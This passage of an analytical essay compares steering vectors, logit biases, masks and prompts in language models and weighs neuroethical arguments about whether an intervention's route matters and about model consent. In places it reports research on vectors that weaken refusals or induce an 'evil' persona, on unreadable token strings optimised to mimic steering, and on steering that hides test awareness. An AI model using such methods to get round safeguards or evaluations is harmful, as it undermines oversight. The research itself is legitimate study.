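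Real models also normalise h, which means rescaling it to a standard size, before they multiply it by W. Writing s(h) for the size of h, the unedited logits are z = Wh/s(h), and the edited ones are

W(h + u)/s(h + u) = [s(h)/s(h + u)] · z + Wu/s(h + u)

A vector added before this step therefore multiplies the original logits by a common factor, much like a temperature setting, and adds an edit whose size depends on the text. As u grows, the factor shrinks towards zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a general version of this for steering at any layer, if the operator steers every position. At extreme steering strength, the logits approach fixed values that depend on the vector but not on the prompt.

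### From a bias to a mask

Suppose the operator subtracts B from the logit of every disallowed token, and Z is the probability the model gave to the allowed ones. The disallowed tokens keep a total probability of

(1 − Z)·e⁻ᴮ / (Z + (1 − Z)·e⁻ᴮ)

A banned token's probability goes to zero as B, the amount subtracted from its logit, grows. Each allowed token's probability approaches P(v)/Z, its probability under a mask, where Z is the total original probability of the allowed tokens. If the operator bans "blue" when its probability is 60%, Z is 0.40. A B of 5 cuts the probability of "blue" to 1%, and a B of 10 cuts it to 0.007%. At 100, the limit of OpenAI's setting, nobody would ever see the word. To imitate a grammar, the operator would have to recompute the biases at every step.

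Extreme activation steering in a model with normalisation leaves every token with some probability, but the preceding text no longer influences those probabilities. A mask that bans only "blue" leaves "green" 2.5 times as likely as "red", as it was without the mask. A mask can therefore preserve more of the model's own preferences than steering that bans no tokens.

### One layer further down

Steering stops being equivalent to a logit edit just below the last layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights and trained a single steering vector at one layer, using rewards for correct answers to maths problems, then repeated this for each layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed over half of the gap between the untrained model and full training.

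The steering vector raised accuracy largely by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues instead added "To" after each problem, without the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. A mask that allowed only "To" as the first word would have the same effect. In this case, a steering vector, a logit edit, a mask and an added word are nearly the same intervention.

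In Llama 3.1 8B, the favoured word was "Step" and the vector helped less. When the software always took the most likely token, adding "Step" worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector also affected every later token.

Vectors at lower layers worked differently from the last-layer vector. The researchers measured how each vector changed the final activation, then compared the directions of these changes on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the Qwen model, the changes from lower layers had similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, but only about 0.21 with the change from the last layer. The vector one layer below the last also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early. When the researchers added this vector after the final layer instead of before it, accuracy fell to roughly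 the level of the last-layer vector. The final layer was therefore transforming the vector in a useful way that no fixed edit to the logits reproduces.

### Examples as evidence and steering as a prior

There is no such exact conversion between prompts and steering vectors, but their effects may follow the same law. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose one based on Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. They use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model answers in line with some concept, such as a personality. A probability of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.6, and a probability of 50% to log-odds of 0.

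In log-odds, Bayes' rule is an addition. The new log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues treat examples in the prompt as evidence for the concept. They treat steering as a change to the prior, because a vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. With N examples and steering strength λ, the log-odds are

L = L₀ + aλ + γN¹⁻ᵅ

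L₀ is the log-odds without either intervention, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the model's answers. Because the exponent is below 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

With invented constants (a = 2.3, γ = 0.46, α = 0.5) and a starting point of −4.6, there are several ways to reach 0:

| Examples | Steering strength | Added by examples | Added by steering | Log-odds | Probability |
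|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 100 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | −2.3 | 9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 | −2.3 | 9% |
| 25 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 50% |

A quarter of the examples provides half of the evidence, and steering can provide the other half. Either half alone leaves the probability at 9%, but together they raise it to 50%, and doubling the steering then raises it to 91%. Small changes can therefore shift the probability sharply when the log-odds are near zero, which matters to an operator who steers a model without knowing how many examples a user will supply.

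The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas, including a narcissist, a psychopath and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each persona, the model was asked whether it would make each of 1,000 statements. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers in character. The formula's predictions correlated with the model's average answers at r = 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fitting. It also predicted how many examples it took for the model to switch to the persona, with r = 0.97. Bigelow and colleagues also tested two other models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and ran a task with swapped sentiment labels. In some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

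These tasks are narrow, and nearly all have only two possible answers. All the vectors come from one method. The formula fits averages better than individual answers, and it fails when steering is too strong.

The fit also doesn't show that steering changes a belief, though the correlation is good evidence that the two effects add together. On any one question, the log-odds between "Yes" and "No" are the difference between their logits, so anything that shifts this difference in proportion to λ gives the same S-shaped curve. A logit edit that favours the in-character answer each time would do this. A uniform push towards "Yes" can't explain the fit, because "No" was the in-character answer for half of the statements. Finding out whether the vector changes the model's judgement or only its answer requires a test like the one Shih and colleagues ran.

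### States that no prompt produces

Even if prompts and steering lead to the same answers, they put the model into different states. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt could produce a given steered activation.

The proof uses a counting argument. The vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many prompts up to any given length, and each one produces a single activation at a given layer and position. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space. If the operator adds a vector to one of them, the probability that the result exactly equals another is zero.

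However, steering vectors aren't random, since operators compute them from the model's own activations. With one pair of prompts, the vector is the difference between two activations, and adding it to the second activation gives exactly the first. The theorem for such vectors excludes this case by requiring at least two prompts on each side of the contrast. Mishra and colleagues also prove that if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the states almost surely separate again at the next. "Almost surely" refers to the random initial weights, so an exception would need very contrived weights.

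The proof's weakness is that it covers only exact matches. It would apply just as well to a vector a billion times weaker, whose effect nobody would notice. It also ignores the rounding that computers do, although the researchers' experiments gave similar results on a model with heavily rounded weights. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how far steered states lie from prompted ones.

Mishra and colleagues steered three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, with one vector that weakened refusals and another that produced an "evil" persona. To search for a prompt that would produce a given set of activations, they tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one whose activation came closest to the target, and moved to the next position. This recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but found no match for steered ones, even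 at the first token. The nearest tokens mostly spelled out the original prompt, and the model gave its ordinary answer to it.

This search covers only prompts of the same length as the original, so the researchers also put up to 64 examples of compliant answers before the question. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama refused less often, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. The prompt with no examples produced the activations closest to those under steering.

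Mishra and colleagues consider the Bayesian account a useful abstraction that doesn't describe the mechanism. That seems right, but the account can still describe a model's answers, because different internal states can produce the same text. If one state gives "blue" a probability of 0.60 and another gives it 0.61, the same random number will nearly always select the same word. Very different states can also make the same word most likely. Someone could even paste a steered model's answer into a prompt and ask an unsteered model to repeat it.

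### Text that imitates a vector

Added text may not be able to reproduce a steering vector's activations exactly, but a close match may be enough to produce the same behavior. In a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) tested whether added text could bring a model's activations close to those produced by a vector for answering in German. With 20 added tokens, four small models replied in German to between 87% and 100% of 30 English prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the text produced German replies to 87% of the prompts and the vector to 90%.

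Akar also turned text back into a vector by averaging the changes that the added text caused in Gemma's activations. This new vector produced German on up to 80% of the prompts. Text was a poorer match for a vector that weakened refusals. In Gemma, that vector worked on half of 22 prompts, and the text worked on about a quarter.

The vector acted only at the few positions between the user's message and the reply, so the result doesn't show that text can imitate a vector that stays on throughout, as Golden Gate Claude's did. The text matched the vector only approximately, and the restriction to real tokens made matching harder. At half the usual steering strength, the added text produced German on 53% of prompts in Gemma. When Akar allowed arbitrary numbers at the input instead of real tokens, the rate rose to 97%. Replacing those numbers with the nearest real tokens reduced it to zero. This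 is consistent with prompts reaching only scattered points in a continuous space.

Most of the strings that worked on many prompts at once are unreadable. They enter through the prompt, where the model could in principle interpret or refuse an instruction, but a human reader would not recognise a request in them. Whether the model takes up a string as an instruction therefore depends on what the text means to the model, not merely on its being text.

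### Which works better

Direct comparisons generally find that steering can change a model's text more than prompting can, but also lowers its quality more. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used both to change the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries. Steering gave more control in small models, while the two were about equal in larger ones. Prompting hardly affected quality, but strong steering first made the models invent facts that suited the target and then made them repeat themselves.

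Combining prompting and steering gave the most control. In Gemma 12B, a prompt plus a steering strength of 0.5 changed the sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without the prompt. The additive model would predict that a prompt reduces the steering strength needed, though Braun and colleagues weren't testing that model.

The sum doesn't always work out. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, asked two Llama models 171 multiple-choice exam questions while trying to make them, for example, funny, formal or empathetic. For steering, they used a commercial tool called Auto Steer, which picks autoencoder features from a description of the behaviour. Another model scored the behaviour from 0 to 5:

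| | Neither | Prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, Llama 8B | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Correct answers, Llama 8B | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| Behaviour, Llama 70B | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Correct answers, Llama 70B | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

In the larger model, adding the prompt to steering weakened the behaviour. The table is less favourable to prompting than it looks, because the prompts barely changed the larger model's behaviour. A fairer comparison would use stronger prompts or weaker steering to measure accuracy at equal behaviour scores. But Sprejer and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from prompting, and 13 to 20 percentage points is a large loss for a gain of half a point in empathy.

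One reason for the damage may be that ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every token, which prompts don't do. Heyman and Vandeputte let a model write a reply with an instruction in its prompt, then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction. The difference between the activations at each token is what the instruction changed there. They trained a steering method to reproduce these differences. It uses a fixed direction d but computes the strength at each token from the current activation:

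h → h + λ · max(0, w · h + c) · d

Training sets d, w and c, and the operator chooses λ. Where w · h + c is negative, the method leaves the activation alone. The next table shows how strongly the models displayed three traits (evil, sycophancy and making things up) on a scale to 100. The researchers tuned each steering method so that its text was as coherent as the prompted text:

| Model | Same strength everywhere, one layer | Strength set by token, one layer | Strength set by token, all layers | Prompt |
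|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 66.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 74.7 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

The first two columns also differ in training, since the constant vector is a difference of averages. A constant vector at one layer, trained the same way as the token-dependent version, reached about 50 to 57, so varying the strength explains only part of the gain.

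The method did less well on formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 72% of them with the best version of the method, compared with 86% with prompting. Some of these instructions contain details such as the number of sections, which a single trained direction can't supply.

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how close the steered imitation came to the prompted activations for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B. From the tenth layer on, it was closer than the activations from another prompt asking for the same trait. An exact match is still almost impossible under Mishra and colleagues' theorem. But if a steered state can be closer to a prompted one than the state produced by a paraphrased prompt is, we can infer little about how unusual the steered state is from the fact that prompts can't reach it.

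### What counts as the baseline

Heyman and Vandeputte had to decide what to subtract from the prompted activations. Their table above uses the prompt's total effect up to each layer, but they also describe a version that isolates what one layer adds. Both are legitimate, and they lead to different conclusions about what the prompt did.

Departure in bits has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose "You love the colour red" in the system prompt raises the probability of "red" to 0.90 and leaves 0.05 for "blue", 0.03 for "green" and 0.02 for the other words. If the prompt counts as an intervention, its departure from the original distribution is 2.56 bits. If it counts as part of the situation in which the model writes, the prompted distribution is the baseline and the departure is zero.

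The choice also changes the figures for everything else. In the right-hand column below, the other three interventions act on the model that has already read the prompt:

| Intervention | Bits, if the baseline excludes the prompt | Bits, if the baseline includes the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.56 | 0 |
| Last-layer steering in the toy model (−1) | 1.07 | 0.09 |
| Bias of 3 on "red" | 1.45 | 0.12 |
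| Mask that allows only "red" | 3.32 | 0.15 |

The prompt displaces more than the vector or the bias on the left, but on the right it displaces nothing and ranks last. Any ranking of the four interventions by departure therefore depends on how one treats the prompt, which the formula doesn't determine. The mask's figures are −log₂ Z, with Z = 0.10 and 0.90.

The baseline has to include some text, because what a model is disposed to say depends on what it has read. A user's question also changes what the model says by many bits, and nobody thinks this makes the answer any less the model's own. Including the user's words and excluding the operator's doesn't solve the problem, because a user can type "You love the colour red" too, with much the same effect.

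Steering vectors raise the same problem as prompts. If an operator built a steering vector into the model's weights, released the result as a new model and used that model as the baseline, the vector's measured departure would also be zero. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, an instruction that appears in every conversation and a vector that is always on would both become part of L₀. Nobody could tell them apart from the model's original inclination without a run from before the operator added them.

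The baseline therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. Grok with its usual instructions was a sensible baseline for the May 2025 episode, but a developer who wants to know what training alone produced would remove those instructions too. If xAI had kept the May instruction for a year, users might have come to see talking about South Africa as normal for Grok, and removing the instruction would then have counted as the departure from the baseline.

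## Does the route into a mind matter?

An instruction that appears in every conversation and a vector that is always on can both become part of the baseline. Still, the vector seems to interfere with the model in a way that the instruction doesn't. A similar question comes up with people, who can become less anxious through therapy, a pill or an electrode in the brain. Philosophers who work on neuroethics, the ethics of brain science, debate whether these routes differ morally even when they lead to the same result.

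### Levy's parity principle

In *Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) defends a parity principle, according to which the means of changing a mind are irrelevant and only the effects on the person count. The principle applies to changes people make to their own minds and to those they make to other people's.

Levy gave two versions of the principle in his 2007 book *Neuroethics*. The strong version relies on the extended mind thesis, the claim that things outside the skull can be part of a person's mind. If a forgetful person's notebook serves as their memory, then rewriting the notebook is ethically on a par with altering the brain, other things being equal. Levy concludes in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* that interventions in the brain are not especially problematic just because they are internal. The weak version does not depend on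 the thesis and holds that any reason against altering a brain counts equally against altering a person's surroundings, as far as the reason applies there too.

*Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the strong version and substantially modifies the weak one. *Against Strong Ethical Parity* denies that theories that minds extend into their surroundings support parity at all, though it allows that something else might.

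Levy has a better argument that doesn't depend on where minds end. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *parity principle* page, he compares interventions that have the same function and finds few problems unique to the new ones. Suppose a manager wants an employee to distrust a colleague, and can either slip the employee a drug that causes suspicion or forge a year of emails. Both leave the employee with unfounded distrust. The emails may well do more damage, because the employee can cite them as evidence, whereas a sudden, groundless suspicion might seem odd even to the employee. Anyone who thinks the drug is worse has to object to something other than its result.

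### Bublitz and Merkel on control

The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue that the route matters because direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities. The person then has less control over the resulting states, and those states reflect less of who the person is.

"Direct" is hard to define. Bublitz discusses the problem in a comment published with a reply by Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*. Every change of mind is also a change in the brain, and therapy too begins with a physical process, so "direct" can't mean that a drug targets the brain while therapy targets the mind. It can't mean that the causal chain is shorter either. A pill that makes someone see psychedelic patterns has to pass through the stomach, the blood and the barrier around the brain. Watching such patterns on a screen involves a shorter chain, yet most people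 would call the pill more direct.

Bublitz therefore defines an indirect intervention as one that reaches the brain through the senses. He argues that people have more control over what they perceive, partly because they can become conscious of it and partly because evolution shaped the whole system to process such input, but did not equip people in the same way to deal with electric currents or magnetic fields. He admits that this claim is partly empirical and may have exceptions, and that a heartbreaking story can also move people in ways they don't fully control.

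In *Why Means Matter*, Bublitz adds that direct interventions misappropriate the brain's mechanisms. He wants the law to prohibit them, with few exceptions, when the person hasn't consented, and to presume that indirect ones are permissible, especially when they count as free speech.

Levy replies that an influence that works through a person's psychology can destroy as much control as a direct intervention, and that some direct interventions are harmless. He also thinks that, for the foreseeable future, indirect interventions threaten autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones. He therefore considers the distinction useless even as a rule of thumb.

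Much of this dispute depends on what counts as an effect. If losing control counts as an effect on the person, Levy can agree with Bublitz about nearly every real case, and the route matters only as evidence of how much control the person has left. They would still disagree about a case where a drug and a conversation would leave a person with equal control. Bublitz could then object only that the drug misuses a mechanism, which seems a weak objection if the person has lost nothing and doesn't mind.

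### Evidence from brain stimulation

If direct interventions produce states that are less a person's own, we might expect people to notice. W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* describes how the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated parts of the exposed brain in awake epilepsy patients to find diseased tissue. Writers on free will often repeat that when Penfield made a patient's hand move, the patient would say Penfield had done it. This is weak evidence because it is an anecdote, not a measured result.

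Later findings are more complicated. In 1991, Itzhak Fried stimulated the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. Patients felt a strong urge to move that seemed to go beyond their own will, according to National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*. In 2009, Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery. When they stimulated parietal areas, further back in the brain, patients felt an intention to move a limb or their lips, or to talk, and described it unprompted with words such as "desire" and "wanting to". With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although the researchers found no muscle activity. When the researchers stimulated the premotor cortex, patients moved but firmly denied it.

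A further experiment, *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness of voluntary actions*, interrupted movements that patients were making on purpose. The table sets the results side by side:

| Area stimulated | What the body did | What the patient reported |
|---|---|---|
| Supplementary motor area | moved, if the current was strong enough | an urge that felt alien |
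| Parietal, weak current | nothing | an intention to move |
| Parietal, stronger current | nothing | having moved |
| Premotor | moved | not having moved |
| Premotor, during a deliberate movement | stopped | no awareness of having stopped |

All of these interventions are direct in Bublitz's sense, but some produced a wish that patients took as their own and others produced an urge that they didn't. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* notes that the supplementary motor area lies on the path from decision to action, so the patients' alien urges came from a region that normally takes part in deliberate movement. The route therefore doesn't determine whether patients feel ownership, and that feeling can occur without movement or be absent when the body moves.

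This evidence doesn't refute Bublitz and Merkel, because their argument doesn't require that people can tell an implanted wish from a real one. A patient who mistakes an implanted wish for a real one has less reason to resist it, and so arguably has less control than someone who feels pushed. Claude Opus 4.1 was in a comparable position when it claimed the word "bread" as its own, though its words are the only evidence and nobody knows whether it felt anything.

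The parietal result comes from only a few patients. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* counts four, one of whom had a tumour near the stimulation site that could have reorganised the surrounding tissue. In that later study, magnetic stimulation of a parietal area produced no sensation of movement, but the stimulation was much briefer and mostly in a different place, and the researchers were looking for sensations of movement rather than intentions.

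### Active and passive interventions

The ethicists Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer want to replace the distinction between direct and indirect interventions with one between active and passive. An intervention is active if it works through the person's own effort, as cognitive behavioural therapy does, and passive if it takes effect without that effort, as deep brain stimulation does. Someone in therapy for anger can notice after a month that they are losing a spontaneity they value, and stop. An electrode may change them too abruptly, or too imperceptibly, for that kind of reflection.

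Bublitz doubts that activity is the right thing to look for. Watching a film about refugees can change a viewer's opinion on immigration with hardly any mental effort, while a person on LSD may work hard at examining what is happening to them. Therapy is also no easier to undo, since its effects can't be reversed, while a doctor can switch off an electrode in minutes. A patient who holds the controls of an electrode is passive but keeps their autonomy. He concludes that control is what matters, and that activity is one common form of it.

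Focquaert and Schermer largely accept this. They say they will consider treating activity as one aspect of control, and they claim only that passive interventions are more likely than active ones to compromise reflection. They place drugs between therapy and electrodes on a scale.

The legal philosopher Elizabeth Shaw makes a different objection in a comment printed with Schermer and Focquaert (2015) in *Moral Enhancement*. A weekly injection could make a person more empathetic gradually, while one visit to a ward full of crash victims could change a reckless driver at once, and nobody would worry about the driver's autonomy. People can't always withdraw from a good argument either. Someone may want to believe that a profitable plan is morally acceptable but be unable to after hearing the case against it.

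Shaw proposes asking whether an intervention changes people by giving them good reasons to change. Moral argument does this, but drugs and electrodes don't. Neither do hypnosis, subliminal messages or deception, although all three work through the mind. A person who wrongly believes they have taken a pill for self-control may show more self-control, but nobody has given them a reason to.

Shaw's test seems the most useful of these because it separates honest persuasion from lying, which Bublitz's definition groups together. But Schermer and Focquaert point out a gap in the test. A person can have excellent reasons to want more empathy or self-control without being able to acquire these capacities by reasoning. Changes to such capacities should be judged by whether the person chooses and endorses them.

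### What would count as a model's senses

A language model has no senses, but tokens are the nearest equivalent. They are how everything outside the network reaches it in ordinary use, and training shaped the network to process them, much as evolution shaped people to process sights and sounds. Training does not normally include steering vectors. On this reading, the three views give the following answers for a single token:

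| Question | Prompt | Steering | Logit edit | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it arrive through the senses? (Bublitz) | yes | no | no, but the chosen word does | no, but the chosen word does |
| Does the model take an active part? (Focquaert and Schermer) | yes, by interpreting it | partly, in the layers above | no | no |
| Does it work by giving reasons? (Shaw) | only if it contains some | no | no | no, unless it forces in text that does |

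Levy would not give a general verdict on any of the four methods. He would judge each intervention by its effects on the model, so two interventions with the same effects would get the same verdict. Those effects would have to include more than the next word. A prompt and a logit edit can make "red" equally likely, but only the prompt might also change which car the model recommends.

The views differ most clearly on watermarks and false prompts. A watermark changes the logits without passing through the input, so Bublitz would have to class it as direct, although it hardly affects the text's meaning. An operator who writes a debunked claim into the system prompt uses the indirect route and can make the model mislead thousands of people. If this were a person's mind, Levy would say we learn very little from the route here, and he would be right. Bublitz could answer that his rule is only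 a presumption, which a harmful prompt can defeat, but then the harm decides the case.

Shaw's test also distinguishes between prompts. "The user has no pot" gives the model a reason to suggest a different dish. "Say red" is an order, and whether it gives a reason depends on who has the authority to issue it. "You love the colour red" gives no reason to love it and works more like suggestion. The unreadable strings that Akar found enter the model as tokens and make it answer in German, so they are a fair equivalent of subliminal messages.

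The experiments give Bublitz some support on control, since models could quote a prompt or drop its claims when challenged, but seldom noticed a steering vector or corrected its effects. However, the experiments used different models and tasks. Prompts' advantage can also change, since training taught some models to detect a certain kind of vector, whereas people don't learn to detect magnetic fields as they grow up.

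### If steering takes text away, why doesn't training?

Steering changes the activations at one or a few layers, and only while it is on, whereas training set every weight in the network. If steering makes a text less the model's own, then training, which is the larger intervention, might seem to imply that none of the model's text is its own.

*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) sets out a similar argument about people by the philosopher Derk Pereboom. In each of four cases, a man called Plum murders a woman called White for selfish reasons, and he meets the conditions that various philosophers consider enough for responsibility. His decision fits his character, he approves of the desires he acts on, he responds to reasons, and he can understand moral ones.

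1. Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, which makes his reasoning more selfish and guarantees the decision.
2. Neuroscientists created him and programmed him from the start to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. His home and community trained him rigorously to reason that way.
4. He is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case. He finds no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum responsible in the later one. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and neither is anyone else whose decisions have such causes.

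Steering resembles the first case, and training resembles the second and third. No model fits the fourth, because developers always choose the training data and the rewards. However, most of the people who wrote the text in that data weren't thinking about shaping a model.

Philosophers answer Pereboom in two ways. Those who take the hard-line reply accept that Plum is responsible even in the first case, since he meets all the conditions. By the same reasoning, a steered text can be the model's own as long as the altered network still reasons properly. The edited bit in the state-tracking experiment might qualify, because the model combined it with the next move as usual, but a vector that only makes the letter B more likely would not. The hard-line reply therefore depends on the distinction between changing a judgement and changing an answer, and it can't treat all steering alike.

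Defenders of the soft-line reply look for a relevant difference between the cases. Buckareff finds one in how Plum's behavior is caused in Pereboom's first case. He starts from the idea that an action is intentional only if the agent's reasons cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson's standard example is a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. The causal chain can also go wrong by running through somebody else's intentions. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions and then decides whether to produce the matching movements. Even if the neurophysiologist always chooses to match them, the neurophysiologist still decides how the body moves. Buckareff argues that the button in Pereboom's case puts the neuroscientists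 in the same position, so Plum doesn't even act intentionally.

This explains well why "red" isn't the model's own word when a mask allows nothing else. The operator has settled the word, whatever the model's scores are. But the comparison with Peacocke's neurophysiologist can be taken too far. Even when nobody intervenes, sampling software that somebody else set up turns the model's scores into tokens. If that alone were enough, no model would ever produce a word of its own. The test has to be whether the second party can ensure a particular result. A mask that allows thousands of words can't ensure any one of them, and a watermark key picked at random isn't meant to produce particular content. A prompt leaves the model to interpret it. Whether steering or a word bias can ensure a particular result depends on its strength.

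Pereboom answers replies of this kind by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into being by accident. No one then intends Plum's decision, but he seems no more responsible for it. Similarly, if a fault in a computer chip happened to add the bridge vector to Claude's activations, the resulting text about fog would depart from Claude's baseline exactly as far as Golden Gate Claude's did.

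For the functional sense of "own", it matters more whether an intervention forms a model's dispositions or overrides existing ones. Before training, a network has random weights and produces noise, so the first round of training has no dispositions to displace. Steering acts on a model that already has some, and fine-tuning a finished model can displace them just as steering does.

Pereboom's conclusion could still be true of praise and blame. If nobody deserves blame for what earlier causes made inevitable, no model does either. But a disposition can be reliable, and persist when a prompt is reworded or the model is challenged, no matter who produced it.

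### Responsibility is not a fixed sum

Steering and training both involve at least two parties, but the operator's contribution does not necessarily reduce the model's responsibility for the text. Some philosophers use the term "pie fallacy" for the assumption that each outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility, so that more for one party means less for another. If two people each fire a shot that would have killed the victim on its own, neither is less responsible for the murder because the other also fired.

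The colour example shows why subtraction fails. Suppose the software draws a number from 1 to 100 and the lowest numbers produce "red". Without a bias, 1 to 10 produce "red", and with a bias of 3, 1 to 69 do. The result also depends on the model. If another model gave "red" a probability of only 1 in 1,000, about 2 of the 100 numbers would produce "red" with a bias of 3, and about 96 would with a bias of 10.

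| | Bias of 3 | Bias of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that give "red" | 69 | 100 |
| Of these, numbers that would not without the bias | 59 | 90 |
| Of these, numbers that would not with the other model | 67 | 4 |

In the first column, the operator makes the difference in 59 of the 69 draws and the model in 67. As with Grok's July posts, the two counts add up to more than the total because most draws depended on both.

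The second column shows that a trade-off can still occur. With a bias of 10, it barely matters which model is running, though this result comes from how logit edits work and is not a general law. A mask that allows only one token goes further and makes the model's scores irrelevant at that position. Prompts can work the other way. An instruction to write a sonnet about red gives the operator complete control of the subject and form, but it also leaves the model fourteen lines to compose where it might otherwise have written one. For steering, the answer depends on whether later layers do more with the changed value than pass it on.

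Two people can also be fully responsible for the same act when one gives the other a reason for it. If a newspaper editor asks for a cruel review and the critic writes one, the critic is no less responsible because the editor asked. If the editor had hypnotised the critic instead, the critic would be less responsible, but because the critic hadn't acted on reasons. A blow to the head with the same effect would reduce the critic's responsibility just as much.

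To measure how much of a text remains the model's own, we have to keep the intervention the same and change the model. We can't find the model's share by subtracting the operator's part from the whole. Departure in bits doesn't measure it either, because it keeps the model fixed.

### Steering, drugging and consent

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares weak steering of a person to an intrusive thought, which most people can ignore, and strong steering to an obsession. Its author tried to steer several Gemma 3 models into saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author presents this as a warning sign, not proof, and commenters object that better vectors might succeed. If the pattern held, models would gain some of the resistance that Bublitz thinks direct interventions take away.

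One commenter prefers to compare steering to drugs. A person on LSD can often recognise and resist its influence. Someone who takes a stimulant for attention problems may welcome the effect, and a model might likewise choose to inject itself with a steering vector. But injecting a model without its consent could be wrong for the same reason that drugging a person is. The commenter felt a little sorry for Golden Gate Claude.

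The post's author thinks the comparison with drugs fails, because no drug makes people believe they have a different name or talk about rabbits in every conversation. Drugs alter general settings of the brain, so a closer match would be changing a model's temperature or forcing it to end its hidden reasoning after a certain number of tokens. This point about mechanism is sound, and it suggests that steering is more intrusive than most drugs, since it can target one belief. But it does not resolve the question of consent, as the commenter replies.

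Consent matters to nearly everyone in the neuroethics debate. Shaw gives a case that Levy's principle handles badly. A person's hormone levels may fall naturally and make risks less attractive, without any loss of autonomy. If somebody else secretly lowers them to change the person's behaviour, the effect is the same, but the interference shows a lack of respect. The same question of respect arises for an operator only if a model has interests that the operator could disregard. The post proposes steering models for safety now and making amends later if people decide that they were persons.

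Anyone who wanted consent would have to decide when to ask. According to the commenter who compared steering with drugs, Golden Gate Claude often tried to talk about something else, but in some conversations it was thrilled to think about the bridge. That enthusiasm can't count as consent, because the vector may have produced it. Asking the unsteered model in advance would be better. Psychiatric patients sometimes make similar agreements, consenting while well to treatment they may refuse during a psychosis. These agreements are named after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. Schermer and Focquaert think that the earlier consent justifies overriding the later refusal. An operator could respect both a model's earlier consent and its later refusal by giving it a tool that switches the vector off.

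Advance consent also suits cases where the model mustn't know that steering is on. In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas distinguish knowing in general that an implant is working in one's brain from knowing each time it acts. Their example, Maya, has epilepsy and finds warnings of coming seizures almost as disabling as the seizures. She chooses a mode in which her implant works without telling her, and they think this can increase her autonomy. Steering that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested is similar. Announcing every use would defeat its purpose, but the developer could tell the model beforehand that such tests take place.

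The question of consent rarely comes up for prompts, logit edits and masks. This may be because a model can refuse a prompt, while logit edits and masks don't change the activations at the step where they are applied. A mask that forces a sentence into the model's reply deserves more thought, because at every later step the model processes that sentence as something it wrote.

Consent would make steering more acceptable, but it would not make the model the source of the vector unless the model chose the vector itself, as a writer chooses to drink coffee. But an operator who trains a model can also train it to agree to steering, and Pereboom's argument about Plum's upbringing would then apply to its consent. The model's answers would be more informative if it accepted some vectors and refused others, and did so consistently however someone worded the question.
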